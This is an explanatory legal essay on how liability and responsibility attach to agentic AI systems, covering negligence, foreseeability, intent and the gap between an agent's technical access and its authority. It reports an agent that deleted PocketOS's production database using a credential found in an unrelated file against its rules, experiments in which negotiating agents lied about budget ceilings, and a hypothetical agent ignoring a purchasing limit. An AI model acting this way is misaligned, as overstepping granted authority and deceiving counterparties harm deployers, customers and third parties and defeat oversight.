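# Legal assessment of agentic AI systems: autonomy, reach, persistence and reviewability

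## What an AI agent is and how the law assigns responsibility

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools and limited human involvement. Businesses use agents to write software, serve customers, advise shoppers and run office workflows, and private individuals use them as personal assistants. Because an agent can alter a record, send a message or make a payment without waiting for anyone, its errors can cause loss before a person notices them. Whoever suffers the loss needs to know whom to claim against and what to prove. Courts, legislators and scholars in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Singapore are working on these questions, mostly using legal rules that predate the technology.

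Definitions of an AI agent vary. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* distinguishes a single AI agent from "agentic AI", which it describes as several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods with minimal supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, sets a more practical threshold. To be included, a product had to start from a general task without step-by-step instructions, use tools at least three times on its own, and be able to change something outside the conversation. The last condition carries the most legal weight, because a system that only produces text leaves it to a person to act.

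### The working loop

A language model on its own only turns input text into output text. It becomes part of an agent when someone connects it to orchestration software, a program that runs the model repeatedly, carries out the actions in its output and passes the results back. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call this program the harness and say it handles memory, passwords, retries and human approvals, among other things. The harness also affects performance, and they cite research on coding agents in which redesigning the interface materially changed the results with the same model.

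In a 2026 briefing on US law, the law firm Baker McKenzie gives the example of an agent that answers customer complaints and issues refunds.

1. A person sets the goal: settle this complaint within the company's refund policy.
2. The model drafts a plan: find the order, check the delivery date, read the policy, then pay or refuse.
3. The model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request naming an operation and the details it needs, such as an order number. The orchestration software sends the request to the order database.
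4. The database returns a result: the parcel came twelve days late. The software adds this to the text that the model receives next.
5. The model revises the plan. The policy allows a refund, but the customer's card has expired, so the next tool call sends an email asking for other payment details.

The cycle of call, result and revision repeats until the task ends or the software reaches a limit on time or cost.

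Given the same complaint, a chatbot would draft a reply and stop, and an employee would decide whether to send it and pay the money. A conventional program might refund every parcel that arrives more than ten days late without an employee looking, but a programmer wrote both the condition and the response beforehand. An agent puts together a course of action that did not exist before someone stated the goal. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes this as the difference between executing a policy and generating one. Automated trading systems, for example, can run unattended for months but only execute strategies that analysts have defined.

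In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) put the same point in terms of control: the human user keeps "goal autonomy" and gives the agent "solution autonomy", the choice of means. When fixed automation goes wrong, a lawyer can look in the code for the rule that produced the error, which a person wrote. With an agent there may be no such rule, only a goal, a set of permissions and a model. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than 20 lawyers, academics and industry representatives to study the subject. The resulting paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), notes that many systems mix the two approaches, combining model-based planning with scripted workflows and rule-based access controls. A court therefore cannot infer much from the word "agent" on a product about how much of its conduct somebody fixed in advance.

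### The companies and people around an agent

Five roles recur in disputes about agents. The model developer trains the underlying model. The agent builder turns that model into an agent. The deployer puts the agent to use under its own authority. The user, who may work for the deployer, gives the agent its instructions. A third party is someone affected by the agent who did not supply, deploy or instruct it. IMDA's working group used nine narrower categories, including suppliers of tools and of agent-building platforms, and listed what each of them controls. The version below condenses that list to the five roles.

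| Role | Mainly controls | Usually does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, model design, safety testing, built-in limits on output | How others adapt the model, instruct it and use it |
| Agent builder | Orchestration software, choice of tools, built-in instructions, points where a person must approve | How the deployer uses the agent, and the quality of the data it supplies |
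| Deployer | The use case, permissions, access to its own data, human oversight | Flaws in the agent's design, failures of outside tools |
| User | The goal, the limits stated in the instructions, any approvals the software asks for | Flaws in the agent's design, failures of outside tools |
| Third party | Very little beyond a complaint or a claim | The whole chain of supply |

One company can fill several roles, or the roles can be split among companies. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent and also builds the agent. HubSpot's Breeze agents run on OpenAI models inside HubSpot's software, and HubSpot's business customers configure them. Staufer and colleagues describe such an agent as a joint product of the platform and the business, neither of which can fully see or control what the other contributed.

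The term "deployer" has different meanings in the literature. In the EU AI Act, the "provider" is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, often the agent builder, and the "deployer" is whoever uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Reed and colleagues find this wording unhelpful and use "deployer" for the company in the middle that adapts a model for a particular use. "The deployer's duties" can thus mean the duties of a software supplier in one text and those of the supplier's customer in another.

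### Five properties with legal consequences

Autonomy is how far the agent chooses and carries out steps without a person deciding or approving them. Researchers grade it on scales that range from the user directing every step to the user only watching. Four other properties tend to change with autonomy.

Reach means the systems, accounts, money, people and places that the agent's actions can affect. More autonomy tends to increase reach, because a person who no longer approves each step has to give the agent accounts and permissions beforehand. The agent's tools limit its reach, so an agent that can only search a company's files can do less damage than one that uses the same model but has a bank login.

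Composition means the parts that make up an agent (model, orchestration software, tools, memory, sub-agents) and who supplies each. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent creates or calls to do part of a task. More autonomy tends to add parts, since an agent that works unaided needs tools and memory and may pass work to sub-agents. It is already normal for an agent's parts to come from several suppliers. Almost all the products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued relied on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, and most of the companies selling those products had not trained the model.

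Persistence is the agent's continuing operation over time, including its memory, its standing permissions and changes in its behaviour. More autonomous agents tend to persist for longer, because an agent that does not stop for approval can carry on for days and needs stored information and lasting access to do so. Zhu and Cai warn against treating persistence as one thing. A conversation record, a memory of earlier tasks, a job that can resume after an interruption and a lasting permission are all different, and an agent can lose one while keeping another, as when it loses an instruction but still has a password.

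Reviewability is how far others can reconstruct, understand and check what the agent did and who was responsible. More autonomy tends to reduce it, because the agent takes more steps and fewer people make or witness the decisions. Products do not always provide a usable record. Of the 30 products in the Index, 10 gave detailed traces of their actions, and 12 offered no monitoring of use or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit. These counts come from public documents up to the end of 2025, and products may have changed since.

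These links do not always hold. Zhu and Cai point out that a model can reason well and have no authority to act. Someone can also give a weak model broad credentials (the passwords, tokens or keys that let an agent act on a system). Each property therefore needs its own evidence in a dispute. A supplier's description of its product as "fully autonomous" does not prove what the product could reach or what it recorded.

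### From the software to a person

Software is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, owe a duty, be sued or pay damages. Some scholars have proposed giving AI systems duties or a legal status of their own, but at present a claimant seeking compensation for an agent's act has to rely on attribution, the legal step of treating an act or its consequences as those of a particular person or company.

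Courts have long attributed machines' actions to people and companies. An August 2026 overview in Solicitors Journal cites *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case in which the machine at an automatic car park took part in forming a contract that bound the customer and the operator. In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 allows contracts made through an "electronic agent" if its action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", and leaves courts to decide when this condition is met. California went further in 2025. According to Baker McKenzie, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but can still raise arguments about causation, foreseeability and the claimant's own fault.

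English lawyers have reached a similar position without a statute. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding legal statement published in July 2026, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. According to *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (SCL, 2026), the statement concludes that existing law can largely deal with such harm without a special regime for AI. Most of IMDA's working group thought the same of many cases under Singapore law, but expected claimants to have serious trouble proving their claims. These are informed predictions, and the overview in Solicitors Journal found no decided case directly on point.

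There is broad agreement that some person or company must be responsible for an agent, but it is harder to decide which one. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on US tort law, objects to the habit of holding either the human who gave the instruction or the company that built the system responsible, when the harm may come from how several contributions combined.

### The legal routes

A victim who has no contract with the defendant usually sues in negligence. IMDA sets out the elements of negligence, which are much the same across common law countries; EU member states mostly have their own fault-based rules, which differ in detail. The claimant must first show that the defendant owed a duty of care. In Singapore, this depends on whether damage was reasonably foreseeable, how close and direct the relationship between the parties was, and policy considerations. The claimant must also show that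 the defendant breached the duty by falling below the standard of reasonable care, and that the breach caused the damage. The damage must not be too remote, which means that a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have expected that type of damage, even if not the exact way it happened. Finally, the claimant must prove the loss and its amount. The claim fails if any of these elements is missing, even if the agent behaved very badly.

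A contract lets the parties decide in advance who bears which risk, through warranties, indemnities and limits on liability. Its weakness is privity, the rule that generally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so a victim outside the supply chain usually gains nothing from promises the companies made to each other.

The law of agency makes one person, the principal, answerable for what another, the agent, does with the principal's authority, whether the principal granted that authority or led outsiders reasonably to believe the agent had it. An "AI agent" is not an agent in this sense, because agency requires two legal persons and an AI system is not one. Courts may still ask, as they would of a principal, what the deployer authorised and what it let others believe.

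Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong committed by someone else, typically an employee. English law has difficulty applying it to an AI system because the system is not an employee and does not itself commit a wrong. An employer can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who causes harm by using an agent at work.

Under product liability, a manufacturer must pay for damage caused by a defective product even without proof that it was careless. An EU directive expressly extends this rule to software and AI systems, and member states must bring the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Singapore's rules remain narrow and do not cover losses caused by AI.

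Regulatory duties apply whether or not anyone has suffered loss. Article 26 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires organisations that use "high-risk" systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent human oversight, look after the quality of input data, monitor the system and keep logs, and suspend use when risks emerge. Reed and colleagues read most of these as duties to take care, not to guarantee a safe result. The Act also gives separate duties to importers and distributors, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) says the main difficulty is making these scattered duties work together across the supply chain.

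These routes involve both liability, which concerns who pays, and accountability, which concerns who must explain what happened and answer for it. The two can fall on different people. In British financial services, senior managers answer personally to the regulator for failures in their area, while a customer who has lost money will normally claim it from the firm. Under strict product liability, the manufacturer may have to pay without anyone having to explain why the software did what it did. A rule can compensate an injured person without making the next accident less likely.

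### An invented example

In this hypothetical case, a furniture maker buys a purchasing agent from an agent builder, which built it on another company's model. The furniture maker's purchasing manager tells the agent to keep the workshop in stock at good prices and, early on, adds an instruction to buy only certified fire-resistant foam. The agent has an email account, access to supplier portals and a payment credential, and it passes some of its work to a sub-agent from a fourth company.

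The agent runs for three weeks and takes 10,800 actions, about one every three minutes, day and night. At some point it drops the instruction about certified foam. It then orders and pays for 48,000 euros' worth of uncertified foam from a supplier abroad, without any employee approving the order first. The maker upholsters chairs with the foam and sells them. One of the chairs later catches fire and burns a customer.

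In this case the furniture maker is the deployer, the purchasing manager is the user and the injured customer is a third party. The customer may want compensation from the maker or from any of the companies that supplied part of the agent. The maker has spent 48,000 euros on foam it had told the agent not to buy, and may try to recover the money from the agent builder, the company behind the sub-agent or the foreign supplier.

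## Autonomy and the test of foreseeable harm

A defendant in negligence is generally liable only for foreseeable kinds of harm. The user of an agent states a goal and leaves the means to the software, so perhaps nobody expected the step that did the damage. How far this helps the defendant depends on how much freedom the agent had and how precisely a court describes what somebody should have foreseen.

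### Measuring autonomy

Reed and colleagues' distinction between goal autonomy and solution autonomy identifies which choices pass to the software, but not how many. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief, proposes a five-level scale for this. At levels 1 and 2, the agent performs narrow tasks under substantial oversight, and liability stays largely with the user. At levels 3 and 4, responsibility begins to move to developers and integrators. At level 5, the agent decides and acts with minimal human intervention, and developers and providers bear more of the liability.

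The model for this scale is British law on self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. Under a 2018 Act, an insurer pays the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Interface draws on both Acts for the principle that liability should follow control.

Autonomy is easier to grade in cars than in agents. The 2024 Act sets up certification for automated vehicles and their operators, so a court can find out whether a given car was allowed to drive itself. A company that buys a purchasing agent has no such certificate to consult. The five levels also combine who decides when and how the agent acts, how broad its tasks are, and which tools and environments it can use. One agent might choose suppliers freely but be unable to place an order, while another asks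 before every order but has the company's bank login. It is hard to say which should rank higher on the scale.

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, a survey of eleven regulatory and policy frameworks, reject the idea of a scale of autonomy. In their view, a system becomes autonomous when someone changes its structure by putting a model that used to answer once into a loop where it acts, observes the result and acts again. On this view, a very advanced model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older model has a great deal once it runs in a loop and can write to a database. They fear that rules written for the highest levels of autonomy will exempt simpler agents that can already do serious damage.

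Osmond and Jego are right that there is a threshold, since a system without tools cannot take an unapproved action, but differences of degree remain above it. Two copies of a purchasing agent can have the same model, loop and tools, yet one may stop for approval before every payment and the other only before payments over 5,000 euros. The second makes many more decisions that no person sees, and a court judging whether the deployer supervised it properly would want to know how many. Osmond and Jego themselves use a term of degree, "Level 3", for the agents they think regulators overlook. It seems better to ask first whether the system can act, and then to describe separately who approves which actions.

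METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their capability, which is different from their freedom to act. Its "time horizon" is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original results had shown the horizon doubling every four months, and the update, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks, found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. A deployer that tested its agent a year ago, and has since accepted each new model from its supplier, may know little about the ways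 the agent can now find to complete a task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can safely work alone. The tasks are self-contained, mostly concern software and have results that a computer can check. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The horizons are also less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

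For a lawyer, the more serious limit is that the horizon is measured at a 50% success rate. No employer would let someone make payments if they got half of them wrong. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, but it notes that measuring 99% would require many more tasks. Neither success rate is close to the reliability at issue in a dispute about an error that occurs once in 10,000 actions.

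### A claim in negligence, element by element

Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent, still under instructions to keep the workshop in stock at good prices, finds that an adhesive supplier charges less if its driver may leave the goods unattended. The agent selects that option. The driver leaves six drums of flammable adhesive next to a heater in a yard that the maker shares with a printing firm, and the resulting fire destroys the printer's paper. Nobody at the furniture maker knew that the option existed. The printer has no contract with the maker or its suppliers, so it sues in negligence.

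The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of July 2026, which Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted, is the fullest guide to how an English court might approach such a claim. It defines AI as "technology that is autonomous". The Law Gazette quotes the statement as acknowledging that courts do not appear to have applied negligence to AI failures so far.

**Duty.** The furniture maker could hardly deny that it owed the printer a duty of care, because anyone who has flammable liquid delivered to a shared yard can expect a careless delivery to endanger the neighbours. It is less clear whether the companies that supplied the agent owed one. In the Taskforce's examples, as summarised in *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), a company that builds software for reading medical scans may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the software was likely to make errors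 that radiologists would miss and that would cause harm. The developer of a general-purpose model may owe one if harm foreseeably follows from a foreseeable use. A purchasing agent is built to order goods, so the printer has a better case against the agent builder than against the model developer. This fits the Taskforce's general view, as reported in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), that careless users and developers of narrowly targeted applications are the more likely defendants.

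**Breach.** An agent cannot be legally careless, so the printer must identify a careless decision by a person or a company. According to Mandagere, a court will often need to examine which AI the defendant deployed and tested, whether the defendant took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. Industry guidance and expert evidence help set the standard. The printer could argue that the maker should not have let software settle the delivery terms for hazardous goods, or that the builder should have tested the agent on such orders. The maker might reply that it had set a spending limit, tried the agent on routine orders and found nothing wrong. The Taskforce offers the maker some support, as it accepts that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system would fail.

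**Factual causation.** The printer must normally show that the fire would not have happened but for the breach. This is simple if the breach was a failure to block unattended deliveries. It is harder if the breach was inadequate testing, because the printer must then prove that better tests would have exposed the tendency and that someone would have acted on the result. The Taskforce suggests that experts can fill some gaps in the evidence through experiments. With an agent, they could run the same order many times with and without the missing safeguard. The results would be frequencies and could not reconstruct what happened on the day, but a civil court only needs to decide what is more likely than not.

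English law also relaxes the "but for" test in certain cases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), where science could not establish which employer's asbestos had caused a worker's cancer, the House of Lords accepted proof that an employer had materially increased the risk. The Taskforce thinks the opacity of AI might similarly lead a court to depart from its usual approach to causation. It also sees no reason in principle to exclude AI from the rule on material contribution. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) says this rule applies when several parties each broke a duty and contributed to one harm, even if no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. The printer might use it against the maker and the builder together. Matthew Lavy, who led the Taskforce's drafting, told the Law Gazette that the gap in proving causation was more theoretical than real, but that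 certainty might have to wait for decided cases. Courts have kept the *Fairchild* exception narrow, so a claimant cannot count on them to extend it to software.

**Legal causation.** An independent act by someone else can break the chain of causation, even where the defendant's conduct was a necessary condition of the harm. The Taskforce treats a criminal's misuse of AI much like the misuse of a knife, for which the manufacturer will not generally be liable. But according to Mandagere, it compares the AI's own acts to those of a child, whose limited autonomy does not usually break the chain even when the child acts deliberately. The agent's choice of delivery option would therefore be unlikely to protect the furniture maker. The driver's decision to put the drums beside a heater gives the furniture maker a more promising argument, since the driver is a person who could have been careful.

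**Remoteness and loss.** The damage must be of a foreseeable type, and the printer must prove the value of the damage, which is easy for paper. If the printer's staff saw the drums and did nothing, a court could reduce the damages for contributory negligence, but that defence never defeats a claim entirely.

### A kind of harm and a particular act

Foreseeability comes up at nearly every stage of this claim, and whether the event was foreseeable depends on how it is described. It is easy to foresee a fire caused by badly stored adhesive, but not one caused by a program that accepted a discount for unattended delivery.

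Courts faced this problem long before AI. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him. The explosion was not foreseeable, but burns from a lamp were, so the House of Lords allowed the claim. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), the Court of Appeal described the accident more narrowly. A cover had slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but not the chemical reaction that made the liquid erupt, so the injured worker lost. Claimants suing the users and suppliers of AI agents will cite *Hughes*, and defendants will argue that their case is closer to *Doughty*.

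The broader description often suits agents better because they take so many actions that a harm unlikely in any one of them can be likely overall. The furniture maker's agent took 10,800 actions in three weeks. If we assume, only for illustration, that each action independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, the chance that all of them were harmless is 0.9999 to the power of 10,800, or about 34%. The chance of at least one harmful action is therefore about 66%.

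Before the run, no one could have identified which action would go wrong, and any given action was very unlikely to cause harm. But harm somewhere in the run was more likely than not. Repeating the calculation with other values shows that the result is sensitive to both the error rate and the length of the run.

| Chance of harm per action | One day (about 514 actions) | Three weeks (10,800 actions) | One year at the same pace |
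|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 85% |

A one-day trial would probably reveal no harm at the middle rate. A deployer that relied on such a trial could honestly say it had never seen the agent cause harm, but it would have had little reason to expect the same over a year. The builder, however, can expect harm somewhere among its customers even if most of them never experience any.

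The assumption of independence is the weak point, because failures bunch together in METR's data on an older model, GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If harmful actions bunch similarly, the chance of at least one in a run is lower than 66%, but the runs that go wrong contain more of them. In the extreme case, where every action in a run is harmful or none is, the chance is 1 in 10,000. Bunching can also help a claimant. If an agent always fails on one type of order, testing that type would reveal the failure, so a deployer or builder that never tested it has a poor excuse.

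A high chance of harm does not prove carelessness either. Hospitals and bus companies know that some accidents will happen every year, but they are liable only if they omitted a reasonable precaution. American lawyers often use Judge Learned Hand's formula from *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947): a defendant who omitted a precaution is careless if the burden of taking it was less than the probability of the loss multiplied by the size of the loss. In the example, the expected number of harmful actions over three weeks is 10,800 ÷ 10,000, or 1.08. If each costs an average of 2,000 euros, the expected loss is 2,160 euros, so a check that halves the risk is worth up to 1,080 euros. English courts weigh the same considerations without the formula.

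A victim can therefore go uncompensated even though the harm was predictable. Lavy acknowledged this gap to the Law Gazette, saying that deployment may have been entirely reasonable and still have caused harm. According to the statement, the risk in such a case "lies where it falls" unless strict liability applies, so the victim bears it.

### Unpredictability as a defence

Some scholars think that harm caused by agents will often fail the test of foreseeability. Reed and colleagues cite Selbst's 2020 argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. They consider agents less predictable than employees, because an agent may confuse correlation with causation or tolerate risks that its user would refuse. They also rely on Fraser and Suzor, who argue that a party can coherently be accountable only if it knows of the risk and can control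 it at the same time. Reed and colleagues conclude that regulation which assumes people can foresee and control the risks may become increasingly unworkable. They do not conclude that firms escape responsibility for their agents.

Osmond and Jego go further and call all of an agent's intermediate actions "inherently unforeseeable by the original developer". Yet they also blame the developer when an agent reads personal data it does not need, because the developer should have restricted its access. These claims are compatible only if a developer can foresee a type of harm without foreseeing the specific action that causes it. For example, a developer that lets an agent write to a customer database can predict that the agent could corrupt a record, even if it cannot predict which one.

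The case against the defence is that developers and deployers create much of the uncertainty themselves when they choose the model, the permissions, the tests and the records. *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay's article on intent in American law, points out that companies can test how an agent behaves under stress. If a company declines to do so in a high-risk setting, a court may treat its ignorance as deliberate. The Taskforce similarly concludes that where a developer failed to record certain inputs it should have recorded, a court may follow *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010) and judge the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's critically.

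This argument is convincing for permissions, tests and missing records, all of which somebody could have arranged differently at a known cost. It is weaker for the model itself. As Reed and colleagues note, a model can produce a plausible explanation of its reasoning that need not reflect how it reached the result, and better record-keeping will not fix that. But a court can still judge the decision to use such a model for the task without knowing how the model works, much as it can judge an employer for giving someone a job without checking their abilities.

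What counts as foreseeable also changes with experience. In July 2026, *The Times* ran the headline "Rogue AI agent hacked rival platform by itself" about an agent from OpenAI. The first company whose agent does something like this may be able to argue that nobody expected it. Later defendants will find that harder to argue, at least if their agents have similar abilities and access.

The Taskforce's statement allows the defence but limits it. The Taskforce considers a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI causes autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". The outcome then depends largely on the system's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and how it was or should have been supervised. The phrase "acts of the kind" favours the broader description in *Hughes*, though the statement does not settle how broad the kind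 should be.

Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes this passage to mean that the more an AI system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. That reading may go too far, since the passage mentions developers and deployers together. Interface would move liability towards the developer as autonomy increases, because the user loses control. Gervais and Nay draw nearly the opposite lesson from the law of agency, under which a principal who delegates more discretion takes on more of the risk of how it is used. They would look first to the business that deployed the agent. Under both approaches, autonomy does not reduce the total amount of responsibility, but a court's choice between them would greatly affect how that responsibility is divided between, for example, a furniture maker and its software supplier.

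A California statute, AB 316, addresses part of the question. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, though they can still show that other people were at fault.

AB 316 only prevents a defendant from treating the agent as a separate wrongdoer. It leaves open the dispute about kinds of harm and particular acts. If the printer's fire had happened in California, the furniture maker could not defend the claim by saying that the agent had chosen the delivery option itself. It could still argue that no reasonable business would have expected a purchasing agent to create a fire risk, or that the driver was to blame. The printer would still have to prove duty, breach, causation and loss.

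### State of mind

Unlike carelessness, some legal claims depend on what a person knew or intended. An AI agent's unexpected act raises a different problem for these claims, because there may be no person who had the required knowledge or intent.

The leading case on automated systems is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Singapore Court of Appeal decided in 2020. B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies on Quoine's platform through an automated program. In April 2017 an oversight at Quoine cut the platform off from outside price data, and B2C2's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. B2C2's programmer had set an extreme price for when the program lacked market information. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had traded under a mistake. That argument depended on whether B2C2 had known of the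 mistake, but no human at B2C2 was involved when the trades took place.

The majority asked what the programmer knew and intended from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, and whether he had expected it to trade at that price only with someone who was mistaken. They found that he had not, and B2C2 won its contract claim. The approach suits deterministic software, which always gives the same output for the same input. The programmer himself had chosen the extreme price in advance, so his reasons for it explain what the program did.

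An agent built on a language model lacks this connection. No programmer at the agent builder decided that the furniture maker should accept unattended deliveries, and examining a programmer's mind would reveal only a general purpose and a set of permissions. The dissenting judge in *Quoine*, Jonathan Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. His test is easier to apply to agents because it does not depend on who wrote the code. The Taskforce cites *Quoine* when discussing breach. For software that has developed through machine learning, the Taskforce suggests looking at the data the developers supplied and how they tested the outputs.

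Gervais and Nay propose a functional account of intent that does not depend on finding a thought. They treat intent as a tool that courts use to decide when a promise binds, how much blame someone deserves and which risks call for stricter duties. Courts have never observed intent directly. In *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954), the court held a man to the sale of his farm, although he said he had been joking, because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed agreement. Courts also attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would therefore let a court treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose and attribute it to the people or companies responsible for the agent, without giving the agent rights or finding it guilty.

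To support this, they ran two experiments on behaviour that courts treat as evidence of purpose in humans. In the persistence experiment, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the test environment obstructed it with missing software, refused permissions, conflicting network ports and a corrupted configuration. The order and severity of the obstacles varied at random over fifty trials. The agent sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different goal and almost never just repeated a failed command. It completed the task most often when all four obstacles were present, apparently because small repairs were then useless and it had to change its whole approach, for instance by switching to another programming language.

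In the other experiment, two agents negotiated a software license with each other, without templates or tactical instructions. All one hundred sessions ended in agreement. The agents produced contract terms that were not in their instructions, and they consistently misled each other, for example by inventing budget ceilings.

Gervais and Nay acknowledge that these were controlled tests of selected behaviour and do not represent all agents, but there are other reasons for caution. No change of goal occurred in fifty trials, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. The trials used a single, clear technical goal, and they did not show whether an agent keeps to every limit it receives along with a goal. The furniture maker's agent failed to do this when it bought the wrong foam. An AI product, Claude Code, designed the experimental setup, ran the trials and made the preliminary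 evaluation with minimal human steering. The article presents this as further evidence of autonomy, but it also means that one AI system assessed the purposefulness of another. Nay also has a commercial interest in the subject as founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which sells AI agents for compliance work.

The experiments are more useful as evidence of what a deployer can be expected to know. Under the US Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gervais and Nay argue that, as evidence of persistent and deceptive behaviour accumulates, companies that release agents into areas such as finance or healthcare will find it harder to deny that they knew of the risk. They suggest that courts may come to use recklessness as the usual standard in such areas and keep negligence for risks not yet documented. This seems too quick,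 because a company can know that agents in general work around obstacles without knowing that a particular agent, with particular limits, poses a substantial risk to a particular group of people.

Liability for the invented budget ceilings depends heavily on whose state of mind counts. Gervais and Nay point to the American rule that a principal is generally bound by an agent's misrepresentations within the scope of the agent's authority, and would apply it to the company that deployed the negotiating software. In English law, according to Freshfields' summary of the Taskforce's statement, a chatbot's false statement amounts to deceit only if the developer or user intended the false output or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it. A company that told its agent to get the best price, and never considered that it might lie, would probably not be liable for deceit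 in England. If the company had seen the same agent invent a ceiling in an earlier negotiation, the other side could argue that it was reckless to use the agent again.

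## Reach: acting through accounts, contracts and other people's systems

An agent's choices affect other people only when some system carries them out. A model that drafts an order for foam changes nothing until a supplier's portal accepts the order. The portal checks the account and password, but it cannot check what the purchasing manager told the agent. Courts will therefore have to deal with acts that an agent was able to perform but that nobody wanted.

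### Technical access and authority

Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent pays an invoice. The orchestration software adds the payment credential to the model's tool call and sends the request to the bank. The bank's system checks that the credential is valid and covers payments of this kind, then transfers the money. It does not check the payment against the instruction to buy only certified foam, because that instruction exists only in the text that the model received. Messages, deletions and orders work the same way.

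An agent's technical access is everything that other systems will do at its request. Its authority is what the person in charge meant to allow. Access is often wider than authority because many services issue only broad credentials, so a key needed for one task also works for others, and because employees leave passwords in files the agent can read. A written instruction limits the agent's authority, but it limits what the agent does only if the model follows it. A restricted credential limits what the agent can do even if the model ignores the instruction.

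In April 2026 these weaknesses combined at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system that developers use for testing. When a credential did not match, the agent searched for another and found one in a file unrelated to the job. PocketOS had created that credential to add and remove web domains at Railway, its hosting company. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, which took nine seconds to delete the live database and the backups that Railway kept in the same place.

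The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who had booked, and Crane spent the day helping them rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Railway now gives customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion requested by a program, as it already did for deletions made through its website.

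Crane was an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers, but Railway does not dispute the central event. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's post on the company's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the same deletion command.

PocketOS had authorised nobody to delete anything, and its project rules and Cursor's built-in instructions barred the agent from taking destructive steps unasked. But Railway received a valid credential belonging to its customer. Hosting contracts commonly make the account holder responsible for what happens under its credentials, which would favour Railway. Crane's best answer is that when he created a key for managing domains, Railway did not warn him that it could also delete a database. The rental firms had no say in any of this, and their most direct claim would be against PocketOS under their subscriptions.

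### When an agent's order binds the deployer

The foreign supplier in the furniture maker's case has delivered the foam and wants to keep its 48,000 euros. The maker replies that it never agreed to buy uncertified foam. Whether there is a contract depends on whether the agent's order counts as the maker's own.

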